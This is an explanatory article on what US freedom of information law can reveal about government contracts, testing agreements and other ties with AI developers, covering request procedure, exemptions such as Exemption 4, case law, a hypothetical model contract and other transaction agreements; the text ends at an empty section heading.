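# What freedom of information law can and cannot reveal about government ties to AI developers

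## How public records requests work and what ties they can reach

Freedom of information laws give the public a right to documents that government bodies hold. In the United States, the main one is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), passed in 1966, which covers federal agencies. In *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, a legal overview for Congress, Barczewski (2024) traced the act to dissatisfaction with the earlier rules. Those rules let an agency withhold a document if it thought secrecy was "in the public interest", and they did not provide for court challenges to a refusal. Most requests today have nothing to do with technology, but by 2026 reporters and watchdog groups were also using FOIA to find out what the government had arranged with AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build large general-purpose models.

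Those arrangements come in several kinds, and the kind largely settles what paper exists to ask for.

| Tie | What it normally leaves on file | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of a model or service | Solicitation, contract and amendments, statement of work, invoices | The buying agency |
| Joint prototype | Often an "other transaction agreement", a deal outside the ordinary procurement rules; progress reports | Mostly the Department of Defense |
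| Model testing | A testing agreement, sometimes a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with a federal laboratory; test plans and results | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models with their developers |
| Release restriction | A directive, licence or voluntary framework; legal memos; letters to the company | White House offices, the Commerce Department |
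| Lobbying | Emails, calendars, meeting notes; lobbying reports to Congress | Whichever office the company approached |
| Subsidy or site deal | Incentive agreement, permits, terms for power and water | Mostly states, counties and utilities |

Purchases leave the most records, since an agency can't properly spend money without a contract, and the contract has to describe the work. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) drew on a FOIA lawsuit by The Intercept to report that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines an instruction. Lobbying leaves the fewest records. A phone call between a chief executive and a cabinet secretary may leave only a calendar entry, and FOIA does not require anyone to write up the call.

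Requests have also gone beyond contracts. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* covers a nonprofit watchdog's lawsuit over records of the government's review of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) describes a lawsuit by The War Horse, a nonprofit newsroom, to learn how senior military officials themselves use generative AI, which no contract would show.

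Agencies publish basic facts about most procurement awards without waiting for a records request, such as the recipient, the amount and a one-line description, but they seldom publish the contract itself. A lawsuit over another dispute can produce documents from companies as well as agencies, but only those relevant to the case, and a judge may forbid the parties to share them.

### Whom to ask, and for what

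A reporter who wants the Department of Defense's agreement with an AI developer, and the emails that led up to it, can request them without showing standing or giving a reason. Any "person" may file a request, including companies, associations, foreigners and foreign governments, although US intelligence agencies may not give records to foreign governments. Only federal agencies are excluded. A rival developer can therefore file the same request, and the main difference is the fee. Commercial requesters pay for search, copying and the time staff spend reviewing the documents, while news organisations pay at most for copying, with the first hundred pages free. An agency must waive or reduce the fee if release would contribute significantly to public understanding of government and isn't mainly in the requester's commercial interest.

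A FOIA request has to go to a federal agency. The act does not apply to Congress, the courts, state governments or private companies, so a letter to OpenAI citing it has no legal force. The Supreme Court held in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) that even a private organization with a federal grant is not covered unless the government supervises it more or less day to day. The act covers some White House offices but not others. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the act, the Office of Science and Technology Policy is covered because it has its own authority to evaluate and fund research, while the National Security Council, the Domestic Policy Council and the vice president's staff are not because they only advise and assist the president. Either kind of office could handle a decision about a frontier model, and a requester may not know which one did.

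What the reporter can get is an agency record. The Supreme Court set the test in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989): the agency must have created or obtained the document, and must control it when the request arrives. It does not matter who wrote it. A safety report that a developer emailed to CAISI can be an agency record just as much as CAISI's own memo about it. To decide whether an agency has control, the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many FOIA cases, looks at four things:

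- whether the author meant to keep or give up control of the document
- whether the agency can use and dispose of it as it likes
- how far agency staff have read or relied on it
- how far it has become part of the agency's files

In *Forsham* the Court held that records an agency had a right to obtain, but never did, were not agency records. If government testers read a developer's report on its own system and took no copy, a request for that report would probably fail, though their notes would be open to request. Records that a contractor keeps on an agency's behalf for records management do count as the agency's. The Washington appeals court once also counted data held by a third party because the agency in effect controlled them, but a New York trial court later declined to adopt that theory.

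Officials' own papers raise a similar problem, which matters most for lobbying. Barczewski describes a case in which the court treated Department of Agriculture officials' calendars as agency records where colleagues used them to run the department's business, but not the calendar of one official who had shared it only with secretaries. A 2016 case about the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy established that work emails in a private account are still agency records.

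It is harder to say whether software counts as a record, and courts have looked at what the particular program does. One court counted a program as a record because it was so closely fitted to an agency's database that its design reflected the underlying study. Another excluded conferencing software from a privately owned laboratory because it revealed nothing about how the agency worked. A general-purpose language model that a department only licenses seems closer to the conferencing software, though the instructions and settings that department staff wrote for it seem more like ordinary records.

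### From request to decision

The request must reasonably describe the records. A House committee once explained this as enough detail for an employee who knows the subject to find them with reasonable effort. A request that specifies a named agreement, a date range and two or three officials' mailboxes will work far better than one for "everything about OpenAI", which is likely to lead to a refusal or a negotiation.

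The agency then has 20 working days to decide whether to comply. The act, in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, allows this to take longer in several ways. The clock starts when the request reaches the right office, or at the latest ten days after an office designated to take requests first receives it. The agency may stop the clock once to ask the requester for information, and again to settle fees. It may also add ten working days in "unusual circumstances", which include the need to consult another agency with a substantial interest in the request. Such consultation must be common for AI, where a single framework or test can involve the Commerce Department, the White House and the military.

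The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in 2013 that within the 20 days an agency must at least state the scope of what it will produce and the exemptions it will claim. The records themselves must follow "promptly", but with no fixed deadline.

A reporter can ask for expedited processing, which moves a request ahead of others in the queue. The reporter must show a "compelling need", meaning either an imminent threat to someone's life or safety or, for people whose main work is informing the public, an urgent need to inform them about actual or alleged government activity. The agency must rule on this within ten days. If it agrees, it must process the request "as soon as practicable", but the reporter still has no set date for a response.

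The agency must then conduct a search reasonably calculated to find the relevant records. Missing a particular document does not by itself make the search inadequate. A requester who already knows that an email exists, perhaps because a company mentioned a related meeting, is in a much better position to press for another search.

### What an agency may hold back

Staff then go through what they found and compare it with nine exemptions, which generally permit withholding and do not compel it. Four matter most for AI developers:

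- Exemption 1 covers information that the executive branch has properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute makes secret, or allows an agency to keep secret under set criteria.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a company or other person.
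- Exemption 5 covers memos and letters within or between agencies that an opponent in court could not obtain, chiefly advice from before a decision and lawyers' confidential work.

Since 2016, the foreseeable harm rule has let an agency withhold information under an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. Congress was most worried about Exemption 5, which agencies had come to use freely to withhold drafts and internal discussion. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Foreseeable Harm Standard* collects the cases on the rule since 2016. In the committee's suit against the FBI, the federal appeals court in Washington held in 2021 that an agency must explain concretely how release "would", not "could", impair its deliberations. When the Environmental Protection Agency argued that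 disclosure would chill frank discussion, a New York judge ordered it to give a more specific explanation.

How much this rule helps requesters depends on the exemption. It helps considerably with internal emails about an AI contract, but hardly at all under Exemption 3, because Congress specified that the rule does not require disclosure of information that another statute exempts. For companies' business information, courts disagree about what sort of harm counts.

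An agency that withholds part of a record must release whatever it can reasonably separate out. For the reporter's contract, that might mean a copy with the prices and some technical passages blacked out. The agency must also mark how much it removed and under which exemption, unless the marking would cause harm. If feasible, the mark must appear where the text was removed. A long redaction marked Exemption 4 in a statement of work is therefore a clue to where the company's sensitive material is.

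### Appeal, lawsuit and the Vaughn index

If an agency denies all or most of a request, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, which then has another 20 working days to respond. The Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), a FOIA ombudsman inside the National Archives, also offers mediation. A requester normally has to finish the appeal before suing, but if the agency misses its deadline, the requester can go straight to a federal district court.

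The court reviews the agency's decision afresh. The agency must justify what it withheld, and the judge may read the documents in private. A requester who substantially prevails may recover lawyers' fees, even if the agency changes its position before judgment. The judge can also allow an agency more time in "exceptional circumstances". A predictable workload qualifies only if the agency is making reasonable progress on its backlog, which few agencies can show at the moment.

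Requesters who go to court have to argue about documents they haven't seen. The usual remedy is a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, in which the agency lists and describes each record it has withheld and gives its grounds for withholding it. The index can be informative even when all the records stay secret. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that the government withheld every record it had found on the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release, but its index still gave the framework document's title, date and length. The index arrived twelve weeks after the request.

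### How requests fare

Government statistics suggest that the reporter may wait longer than the month or so the rules imply. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) reports that agencies received 1,707,197 requests in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025. That was a record, and almost 14% more than the year before. The backlog of requests pending beyond the legal time limit rose 27% to 339,671. Agencies had the equivalent of 4,823 full-time staff for this work, down from 5,628 a year earlier. Even requests that agencies class as simple took 49 days on average.

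Agencies released records, in full or in part, for about 47% of the requests they processed. They decided 824,767 requests on the exemptions, releasing the records in full in 18.9% of those cases and in part in 74.8%, and refusing outright in 6.3%. They closed another 810,290 requests for other reasons. The most common was that they found no records, which happened in 30% of all processed requests. A partial release can be a contract with one telephone number blacked out or one with nearly everything blacked out.

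These figures are little help in estimating the odds of obtaining a copy of an AI contract. The Department of Homeland Security receives 60% of all requests, largely from people seeking their own immigration files or from their lawyers, so its caseload dominates every average. The same skew appears in the exemptions cited, about 85% of which are for personal privacy or law enforcement techniques. Exemption 1, which covers classified material, accounts for 0.21%, and Exemption 4, which covers company secrets, for 0.68%, although these are the exemptions a request about an AI developer is likely to run into. Agencies report the figures by office and outcome but not by subject, so they can't show how often requests about AI succeed.

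Figures for individual agencies are more useful, at least on delay. *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (OGIS, 2026) compares FOIA staff and backlogs across 25 of the largest agencies. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, went from about 20 full-time FOIA staff to fewer than 14, and its backlog rose from 354 to 945. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, lost 26% of its staff while its backlog grew 40%. The Department of Defense kept almost all of its staff, but its backlog grew 42% to 30,476, and its spending on processing requests fell from $99 million to $65 million. Appeals there took 195 days on average, about twice the government-wide figure and several times the legal limit.

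Commerce still handled its simple requests in under 30 days on average, according to the Department of Justice. A request for a developer's contract is unlikely to be simple, because the agency may have to search several offices and usually has to ask the company whether it objects to disclosure.

Filing requests has also become harder. Shaw (2026), in *Is There Anyone Who Can Respond to My FOIA Requests?*, described being sent between three apparently abandoned inboxes and two web portals while trying to file one request with the government's personnel office. More than 600 information specialists have left the government since the start of the second Trump administration, by Shaw's reading of official workforce data. MuckRock (2026), a group that helps people file requests, noted that agencies now send more letters asking whether a requester is "still interested", and often close the case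 within days if they get no reply. The news outlet NOTUS cited a Washington Post count of at least 26 court cases in which agencies linked staff cuts to a reduced ability to answer requests.

Delay can damage reporting on AI as much as redaction does. Adam Marshall, who has litigated FOIA cases for journalists for more than a decade, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that many reporters no longer use the law for anything with a shorter deadline than a book. A contract that takes a year to obtain may well describe a model that its developer has since replaced. Suing is the main way to get records faster, which favours newsrooms and nonprofits with lawyers. The Intercept, The War Horse and Protect Democracy, the group that requested the White House framework, all went to court.

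## When a company's business information may be withheld

An agency that blacks out part of an AI contract will often cite Exemption 4, which covers companies' business information. The agency must show either that the information is a trade secret, or that it is commercial or financial, came from a "person" outside the federal government, and is "privileged or confidential". Since 2016 the agency has normally had to show foreseeable harm from disclosure as well.

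FOIA doesn't define "trade secret", "commercial" or "confidential", so the courts have had to, and they don't all agree. Most federal appeals courts are numbered and cover a group of states. The Ninth Circuit includes the west coast, for example, and the Second Circuit includes New York. The D.C. Circuit covers Washington, D.C. Each appeals court's rulings bind only the trial courts below it. Requesters may sue in Washington, D.C., where they are based or where the records are, so they can sometimes choose a court more likely to favor disclosure.

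### Trade secrets

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 4* describes two definitions of a trade secret that courts have used. The older one covers any formula, device or compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it, which could include a price list. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit adopted a narrower definition, which covers only a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make or process goods and that results from innovation or substantial effort. The information must relate directly to how the company makes its product.

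The narrower definition excludes a good deal of safety information. The 1983 case concerned reports of adverse reactions to lenses implanted in the eye, and the judges thought the reports had little to do with how companies made the lenses. In 2001 the same court refused to treat the physical and performance characteristics of airbags as trade secrets, because they didn't show how to manufacture an airbag.

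In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia took a broad view of what counts as a production process. In *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026), a nonprofit sought two documents that Tyson Foods had filed to get a "climate friendly" label for a brand of beef. They were Tyson's method for counting greenhouse gas emissions and a table of the points in production where emissions arise. The nonprofit argued that these only assessed the beef's effect on the climate. Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the calculations were part of making the product because Tyson couldn't sell the beef under that label without them.

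An AI developer's method of training a model looks like a trade secret under either definition, while test scores for the finished model look more like the airbag data. Tests that a developer runs during training, to decide what to change next, are harder to classify. After the Tyson ruling, a developer could argue that those tests are part of how it makes the model.

### What counts as commercial

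Most of an AI contract isn't a trade secret in the narrow sense, so to withhold it, the agency has to show that the information is commercial or financial. "Commercial" has a broad meaning, but several recent rulings have limited it.

In *CREW v. DOJ* (2023), the Bureau of Prisons had withheld the names of companies that supplied and tested pentobarbital, a drug it used in executions. The bureau said that publicity could make these companies lose business or leave the market. The D.C. Circuit held that the information must be commercial in itself, and that harmful commercial consequences from disclosure don't make it commercial. The court sent the case back because the bureau hadn't shown that the names met this standard. The watchdog group that sued had not challenged the redaction of price negotiations, which the court regarded as plainly commercial.

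In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the Ninth Circuit applied the same idea to federal contractors' workforce data. A reporter had asked for the forms on which contractors reported how many people they employed in each of ten job categories, by sex, race and ethnicity. The Labor Department argued that headcounts reveal how much a company can sell. Allied Universal, for example, sells security guards' time, so the number of guards it employs limits how many hours it can sell. The judges answered that nobody could work out its sales without also knowing the guards' schedules, wages and locations. The department also argued that a diverse workforce helps a company compete, but the judges found that the figures didn't describe any sales or profits. They upheld an order to release the forms.

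Under the judges' own definition, information is commercial if someone made it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. They also listed what courts have accepted as commercial, including prices, customers' names, contract terms and forecasts of future business. The ruling might help a reporter find out how many engineers an AI developer employs, but it is little help in finding out what the developer charges.

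In May 2026 the Sixth Circuit took a broader view of what companies may protect, in *Energy and Policy Institute v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026). A watchdog group had asked the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, for an insurance policy and for its correspondence with two industry groups run by a law firm, McGuireWoods. The judges held that the firm's legal updates were commercial because they were the product it sold, and that the industry groups' membership lists were in effect the firm's client lists. They also accepted that the policy's coverage dates and list of insured sites were commercial. But they found no legal basis for withholding the name of the insurance employee who had negotiated the policy. TVA's lawyer could say only that the insurer had called the name confidential commercial information.

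### Where the information came from

The information must also come from a "person", which can be a company, an association or an individual but not a federal agency. An agency can't use Exemption 4 for what it wrote itself, although it is often hard to separate the agency's work from the company's.

One court held that the terms of Federal Reserve loans to private banks did not come from the banks. A reader could infer from the terms what a bank had asked for, but the terms didn't exist until the Federal Reserve approved the loan. Another court let an agency redact its own audit report where the report repeated a contractor's cost figures. A third court refused to allow redactions to an audit of a hospital's billing, because the agency had added its own analysis.

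Both sides usually shape a negotiated contract, and the loan ruling suggests that its final terms belong at least partly to the government. The Sixth Circuit held that the watchdog group had raised a similar argument about TVA's insurance policy too late. The judges added that the argument would have failed anyway, because any changes TVA might have insisted on could not be separated from the insurer's confidential assessment of the risk.

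"Privileged" matters less. It mostly means confidential communications between a lawyer and a client, and few cases turn on it.

### What counts as confidential

For 45 years, courts limited the exemption mainly through their reading of the word "confidential". In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that commercial information was confidential only if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future or substantially harm the supplying company's competitive position. Other appeals courts adopted versions of this test. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit limited the test to information that companies had to hand over. For information a company had volunteered, the court asked only whether the company would normally keep it from the public.

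The Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) ended the requirement to show that releasing a company's information would cause substantial competitive harm before withholding it. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps each year. At trial, the department's witnesses said that rivals could use the figures to decide where to open stores and whose customers to pursue. The judge accepted that release might cause some competitive harm, but not that the harm would be substantial, and ordered the department to release the figures. The department chose not to appeal but told the retailers, and their trade association took over the case.

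The trade association won. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that "confidential" ordinarily meant private or secret when Congress passed FOIA, and that no dictionary of the time mentioned competitive harm. *National Parks* had relied heavily on testimony about a different bill that never became law. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. He wrote that a tool for examining how officials deal with companies "should not be unavailable whenever government and business wish it so".

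Under the majority opinion, information is confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The owner must always meet the first condition. The majority did not decide whether the government's promise is also required, because the Department of Agriculture had long given retailers one.

Seven years later the question is still open. The Sixth Circuit did not decide it in 2026 because TVA had signed confidentiality agreements with everyone involved. Trial judges in Washington have not required a promise of confidentiality where a company volunteered the information, and Judge Mehta followed them in the Tyson case. The question therefore matters mainly when an agency demands information without saying how it will treat it. An agency can avoid the question in an AI contract by adding a confidentiality clause, but no clause can make information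 confidential once the developer has published it.

### How much harm an agency must show

The newspaper made its request before Congress enacted the foreseeable harm rule in 2016, so the justices had no reason to consider it. Requesters have since used the rule to regain some of what they lost in 2019.

Trial judges have disagreed about what the rule requires under Exemption 4. In 2019, a judge in northern California held that the exemption protects confidentiality itself. On that view, an agency would always meet the rule, since any disclosure ends confidentiality. The same year, a judge in Washington, D.C., held that an agency must explain how disclosure would cause genuine harm to the company's economic or business interests, and so discourage others from submitting similar information.

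The Second Circuit's *Seife v. FDA* (2022) was the first appeals court ruling on the point. Charles Seife, a science writer, wanted clinical study records that the drug company Sarepta had given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had approved Sarepta's muscular dystrophy drug even though the staff who reviewed the application unanimously recommended against it. The agency released more than 45,000 pages with some passages blacked out. The government argued that loss of confidentiality was enough harm to justify withholding those passages, while Seife argued that the harm had to be a calculable fall in the information's economic value.

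The judges rejected both positions. The harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests, because otherwise the 2016 rule would add nothing, but no one has to quantify it. A Sarepta executive had described how rivals could use the data to take shortcuts in their research, design their own studies and predict the company's next moves. Seife's own expert conceded that some of the data had a "small incremental value to competitors". The judges found this evidence sufficient and ruled against Seife.

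An agency in the Second Circuit must show some commercial harm, but the harm needn't be substantial, and the evidence can come from an executive of the company that wants the secrecy. This test is easier to meet than the old one, but agencies still fail. According to an opinion published by law.co in a case over the drug Levaquin, the FDA offered no evidence of foreseeable harm, and the judge refused to approve its redactions until it did.

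The Sixth Circuit assessed TVA's records by category. It accepted that releasing legal advice and client lists would harm the law firm. But it held that TVA should not have withheld emails about scheduling a meeting, naming one of the groups or using the firm's messaging platform, because it could not see what harm their release would cause. The insurance policy had lapsed, but the judges thought its pricing would still be useful to a rival because the power plants hadn't changed. An AI developer would find it harder to argue this about the price of a model it has since withdrawn, though an old discount might still show how it bargains.

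Varadarajan (2024) argues in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* that the 2019 ruling made it easier for firms to hide damaging information, but that two later appeals court decisions offer a way to reduce its effects.

### The Trade Secrets Act

An agency doesn't have to show foreseeable harm if another law prohibits disclosure. Companies and agencies have cited the Trade Secrets Act as such a law. Under the act, a federal employee who discloses confidential business information without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that the act covers at least as much as Exemption 4. If the act counts as a law that prohibits disclosure, the foreseeable harm rule would hardly ever apply to company information.

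However, the argument is somewhat circular. The Trade Secrets Act forbids only disclosures that the law does not authorise. FOIA authorises any disclosure it requires, but whether it requires one depends on whether the harm rule applies. The Second and Ninth Circuits both decided their cases without settling this. The Second Circuit did note that Congress exempted Exemption 3 from the harm rule by name and said nothing similar about Exemption 4. It would be odd if Congress had meant the Trade Secrets Act to exempt Exemption 4 as well without saying so.

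### How a company can object

An agency has to notify the company that supplied information before releasing any of it that might fall under Exemption 4. Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, requires the agency to give the company a reasonable time to object and explain why. For an AI contract, the developer normally sees the document before the reporter who requested it and proposes its own redactions. In the Seife case, the FDA and Sarepta spent August 2017 adding and removing redactions.

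Many companies don't object to disclosure. The workforce request covered more than 24,000 contractors, according to *Ninth Circuit Affirms That FOIA Exemption 4 for Confidential Commercial Information*, a law firm's account of the case. The Labor Department received objections from 4,762 companies, at most about a fifth of the total. It released the reports of the contractors that had not objected and withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 contractors that had objected.

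When a company objects to a release, the agency must still make its own decision. In the TVA case, McGuireWoods dropped some of its objections after the watchdog group sued, and TVA then released 166 documents it had twice withheld. TVA said nearly all of them were public documents attached to an email. It argued that it owed no legal fees because the law firm, not the agency, had changed its mind. The Sixth Circuit held that the decision to release had always been TVA's, so the group could be eligible for fees. The ruling gives agencies some reason to check a company's objections before a requester sues.

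A company that fails to persuade the agency can sue to stop the release, in a case known as a reverse FOIA suit. The Supreme Court set out the basis for these suits in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), when the carmaker tried to keep the government from releasing records about its workforce. The justices held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but do not require it to, so Chrysler could not use FOIA to block the release. It also could not sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act. But it could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions, and argue that the Trade Secrets Act prohibited the release.

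The combination leaves agencies less freedom than FOIA alone would. If a developer's prices fall under Exemption 4, an official who publishes them anyway risks a lawsuit and, at least in theory, prosecution.

A company can also join a case that a requester has brought, as Sarepta did, but it has to meet the deadlines. In an earlier dispute, the software company Synopsys appealed an order to release workforce reports. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal in 2022 because Synopsys had filed it too late, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

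### An invented AI contract

Suppose the Commerce Department pays a fictional developer, Larkfield, for two years' use of a language model called Alder. A reporter requests the contract and its attachments, and Larkfield objects to releasing anything except its name.

| Item | What the department would probably do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total price | Release | The government normally publishes it already |
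| Unit price | Withhold | Rivals could use it to underbid |
| Usage limits | Could go either way | Depends on the kind of limit and who wrote it |
| Safety test results | Could go either way | Depends on who ran the tests |
| Model design | Withhold | Trade secret |
| Customer list | Withhold | A standard example of commercial information |
| Clauses drafted by the agency | Release | They did not come from Larkfield |
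| Name of the model | Release | Usually public |

**Prices.** The total price is commercial information, but it stops being confidential once the department posts the award. Unit prices, such as the charge per user, usually stay private. In an earlier TVA case, a judge upheld the redaction of rates, pricing and terms in two companies' contracts, according to the Department of Justice's summary, *S. Env't L. Ctr. v. TVA* (2023). The Climate Litigation Database reports that the judge found disclosure would cause the companies competitive harm. Another judge accepted that rivals could undercut the University of Pittsburgh if they saw its pricing for a research grant, according to an opinion on law.co.

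If Larkfield publishes its standard rates, the department can't call those rates secret, though it could still withhold a discount. The department might also black out the number of users, since the reporter could otherwise divide the total by that number to get the price per user.

**Usage limits.** A cap on how many queries staff may send is much like a quantity in any other sales contract, so the department would probably withhold it. It is less clear whether it could withhold rules about what staff may use Alder for. If the contract repeats Larkfield's published policy, the rules aren't confidential. If Larkfield agreed to relax the policy for this customer, the change is a term of the deal, and courts generally treat such terms as commercial.

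The reporter's best argument would then be that the department had not shown how disclosure would cause harm. TVA could not explain how a rival would profit from knowing how a law firm emailed its clients. The department might have the same trouble with a clause that forbids using Alder to monitor staff. Larkfield would answer that its other customers would ask for the same concessions. A judge could reasonably accept that argument for some clauses but not others.

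Larkfield's own safety test results are probably commercial, since the D.C. Circuit has said that medical device makers' safety data and nuclear plant safety reports are. They would also be confidential if Larkfield had never published them, and the company could say that releasing them would show rivals where Alder is weak. Results that the department's own staff produced are different because they did not come from Larkfield, except where they repeat what the company supplied.

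Even then, the department might claim another exemption. When the publisher Tax Analysts asked the Internal Revenue Service for "data cards" on its AI models, the agency argued that an exemption for law enforcement techniques protected much of their content. The Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview* records that in October 2026 the judge ruled partly for each side.

**Model design and customers.** Even the narrow definition of a trade secret covers information like a description of Alder's architecture and training, unless Larkfield has published it. When Congress was drafting FOIA, it gave customer lists as an example of private business information, and the government withheld customer lists in 2026 in the dispute over the White House framework for reviewing AI models. But a customer that Larkfield names on its website is no longer a secret. The Sixth Circuit told the trial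 court to make sure TVA released the names of an industry group's current members because the group displayed their logos on its home page.

**The agency's clauses and the model's name.** Standard government clauses are the easiest part of the contract to obtain. Clauses the department wrote for this deal should also be open, though Larkfield could argue some of them would reveal its own offer. The name "Alder" describes what Larkfield is selling, so it may well be commercial, but it's hardly confidential if the company advertises it. If Alder were the code name of an unreleased model, the department could make a reasonable case for withholding it.

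The reporter would get a partly redacted contract. The Department of Defense also redacted parts of its contracts with four AI developers when it released them. If a state agency had bought Alder, that state's trade secret rules would apply.

### Do companies share more when their secrets are safe?

The main argument for Exemption 4 is that the government needs information that only companies have, and that companies will withhold it if they expect it to reach the press or competitors. In 2019 the Supreme Court noted that FOIA balances disclosure against other interests, which may include reassuring companies about how their information will be treated so that they cooperate with federal programmes.

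A common argument for disclosure is that a supplier who wants a government contract will share its information even if it might become public. A developer can't sell to the Commerce Department, for example, without telling it the price. The D.C. Circuit's old distinction between required and volunteered information partly reflected this, because a company had to prove more to protect information it was required to submit. The Supreme Court saw no good reason to read the word "confidential" in two ways, so a bidder for a large contract now gets much the same protection as a company that volunteers information and gets nothing in return.

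There is little evidence on either side. The reply is supported by the fact that federal agencies kept finding contractors between 1974 and 2019, when courts often required proof of substantial harm to withhold information. But we can't tell from this what companies left out of their submissions, or which ones never bid. The low rate of objections to releasing workforce data suggests that many contractors don't much mind disclosing it, though they would surely mind more about disclosing their prices.

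The execution drug case offers some support for the other side. The Bureau of Prisons said that campaigning by opponents of the death penalty had made pentobarbital hard for governments to buy. The D.C. Circuit answered that Exemption 4 doesn't protect the government's own interest in finding suppliers, and that Congress could pass a secrecy law if it wanted one, as several states have. The suppliers feared protest more than competition. An AI developer with military customers might too, and under this ruling that fear alone would not justify withholding its name.

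Secrecy probably matters most where a developer can refuse to share information, for example when the government asks to test a model before its release. The developer loses no sale by refusing, and a leak could harm it considerably. The risk of refusal is a weaker reason to withhold the terms of a purchase, because a developer that wants the sale has every incentive to supply whatever the agency asks for.

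## Partnership agreements with their own secrecy rules

Exemption 4 can protect information that a company gives the government under any kind of agreement. For some agreements, the information is also protected by a secrecy rule in the statute that authorises them. An agency can apply such a rule through Exemption 3, without having to show that disclosure would cause foreseeable harm.

The Department of Defense uses other transaction agreements (OTAs) to develop prototypes, and federal laboratories use cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) for joint research. Neither governing statute makes the agreements themselves secret for five years, although both mention five years of protection.

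### Why agencies use other transaction agreements

An OTA is not legally a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement, so the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchases, doesn't apply to it. Officials and companies can start from a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate their own terms, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Congress first allowed these deals in 1989, for the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It later extended them to the whole Defense Department, and from research to prototypes and production. The department's spending on prototype and production OTAs grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024.

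The military usually uses OTAs to attract firms that don't normally sell to it. Such firms have told GAO they worry about losing rights to their technology, how long a contract takes, and having to set up an accounting system that only the government requires. In March 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, made OTAs a default choice for buying software. A prototype deal must still meet at least one of four conditions, such as industry sharing the cost or a "nontraditional" contractor taking part. The condition about nontraditional contractors is not very demanding, since GAO's table lists Microsoft as one.

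*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, describes what the government gives up when it uses other transaction agreements (OTAs). A 1962 law requires a company that wins a large contract without enough competition to submit data on its costs and prices and certify that they are accurate. OTAs are exempt from this requirement and from the statutes that require competition. Under OTAs, companies can also keep more of the rights to technology that the government paid them to develop.

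For FOIA requests, the exemption from submitting cost data matters most, because an agency can't release a cost breakdown that the developer never submitted. But an ordinary contract might not have required one either. Toh and Ayoub note that purchases of commercial products are exempt from the same requirement, and a language model that thousands of businesses already use would probably qualify.

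### What the five-year rule covers

The secrecy rule for OTAs is in section 4021 of title 10, the U.S. Code's *Research projects* section. Congress added the rule in 1997. For five years after the department receives certain information, its disclosure under FOIA "is not required, and may not be compelled". The rule covers three kinds of information:

- "A proposal, proposal abstract, and supporting documents"
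- "A business plan submitted on a confidential basis"
- "Technical information submitted on a confidential basis"

The company must also have submitted the information in a process that could have led to an award, so losing bids get the same protection as winning ones. Prototype deals under 10 U.S.C. 4022 use the authority of section 4021, so the rule very probably protects bids for them too.

The list doesn't include the signed agreement. The rule covers what one side submits in the hope of an award, whereas both sides produce the agreement at the end of the process. On an ordinary reading, the department can't use section 4021 to withhold a whole agreement. The rule also doesn't cover the department's own assessment of a bid or its staff's drafts. It probably doesn't cover technical reports that a developer sends after signing, unless the developer sends them to win further work. The department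 would need another exemption to withhold any of these, though it would often have one.

The law is less clear about a passage from the proposal that ends up in the agreement. Section 4021 protects "information", so the department could argue that a technical description stays protected wherever it appears. In ordinary procurement, 10 U.S.C. 3309 bars the military from releasing competitive proposals under FOIA, with no time limit, unless the contract sets out the proposal or incorporates it by reference. Section 4021 has no such exception. An ordinary bid therefore stays secret longer than a bid for an OTA, but it may be easier to obtain once it becomes part of a contract.

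The phrase "may not be compelled" also means that section 4021 does not forbid the department to publish a proposal, although the Trade Secrets Act may. After five years the department can still invoke Exemption 4, but it then normally has to show foreseeable harm.

### The Pentagon's 2025 awards

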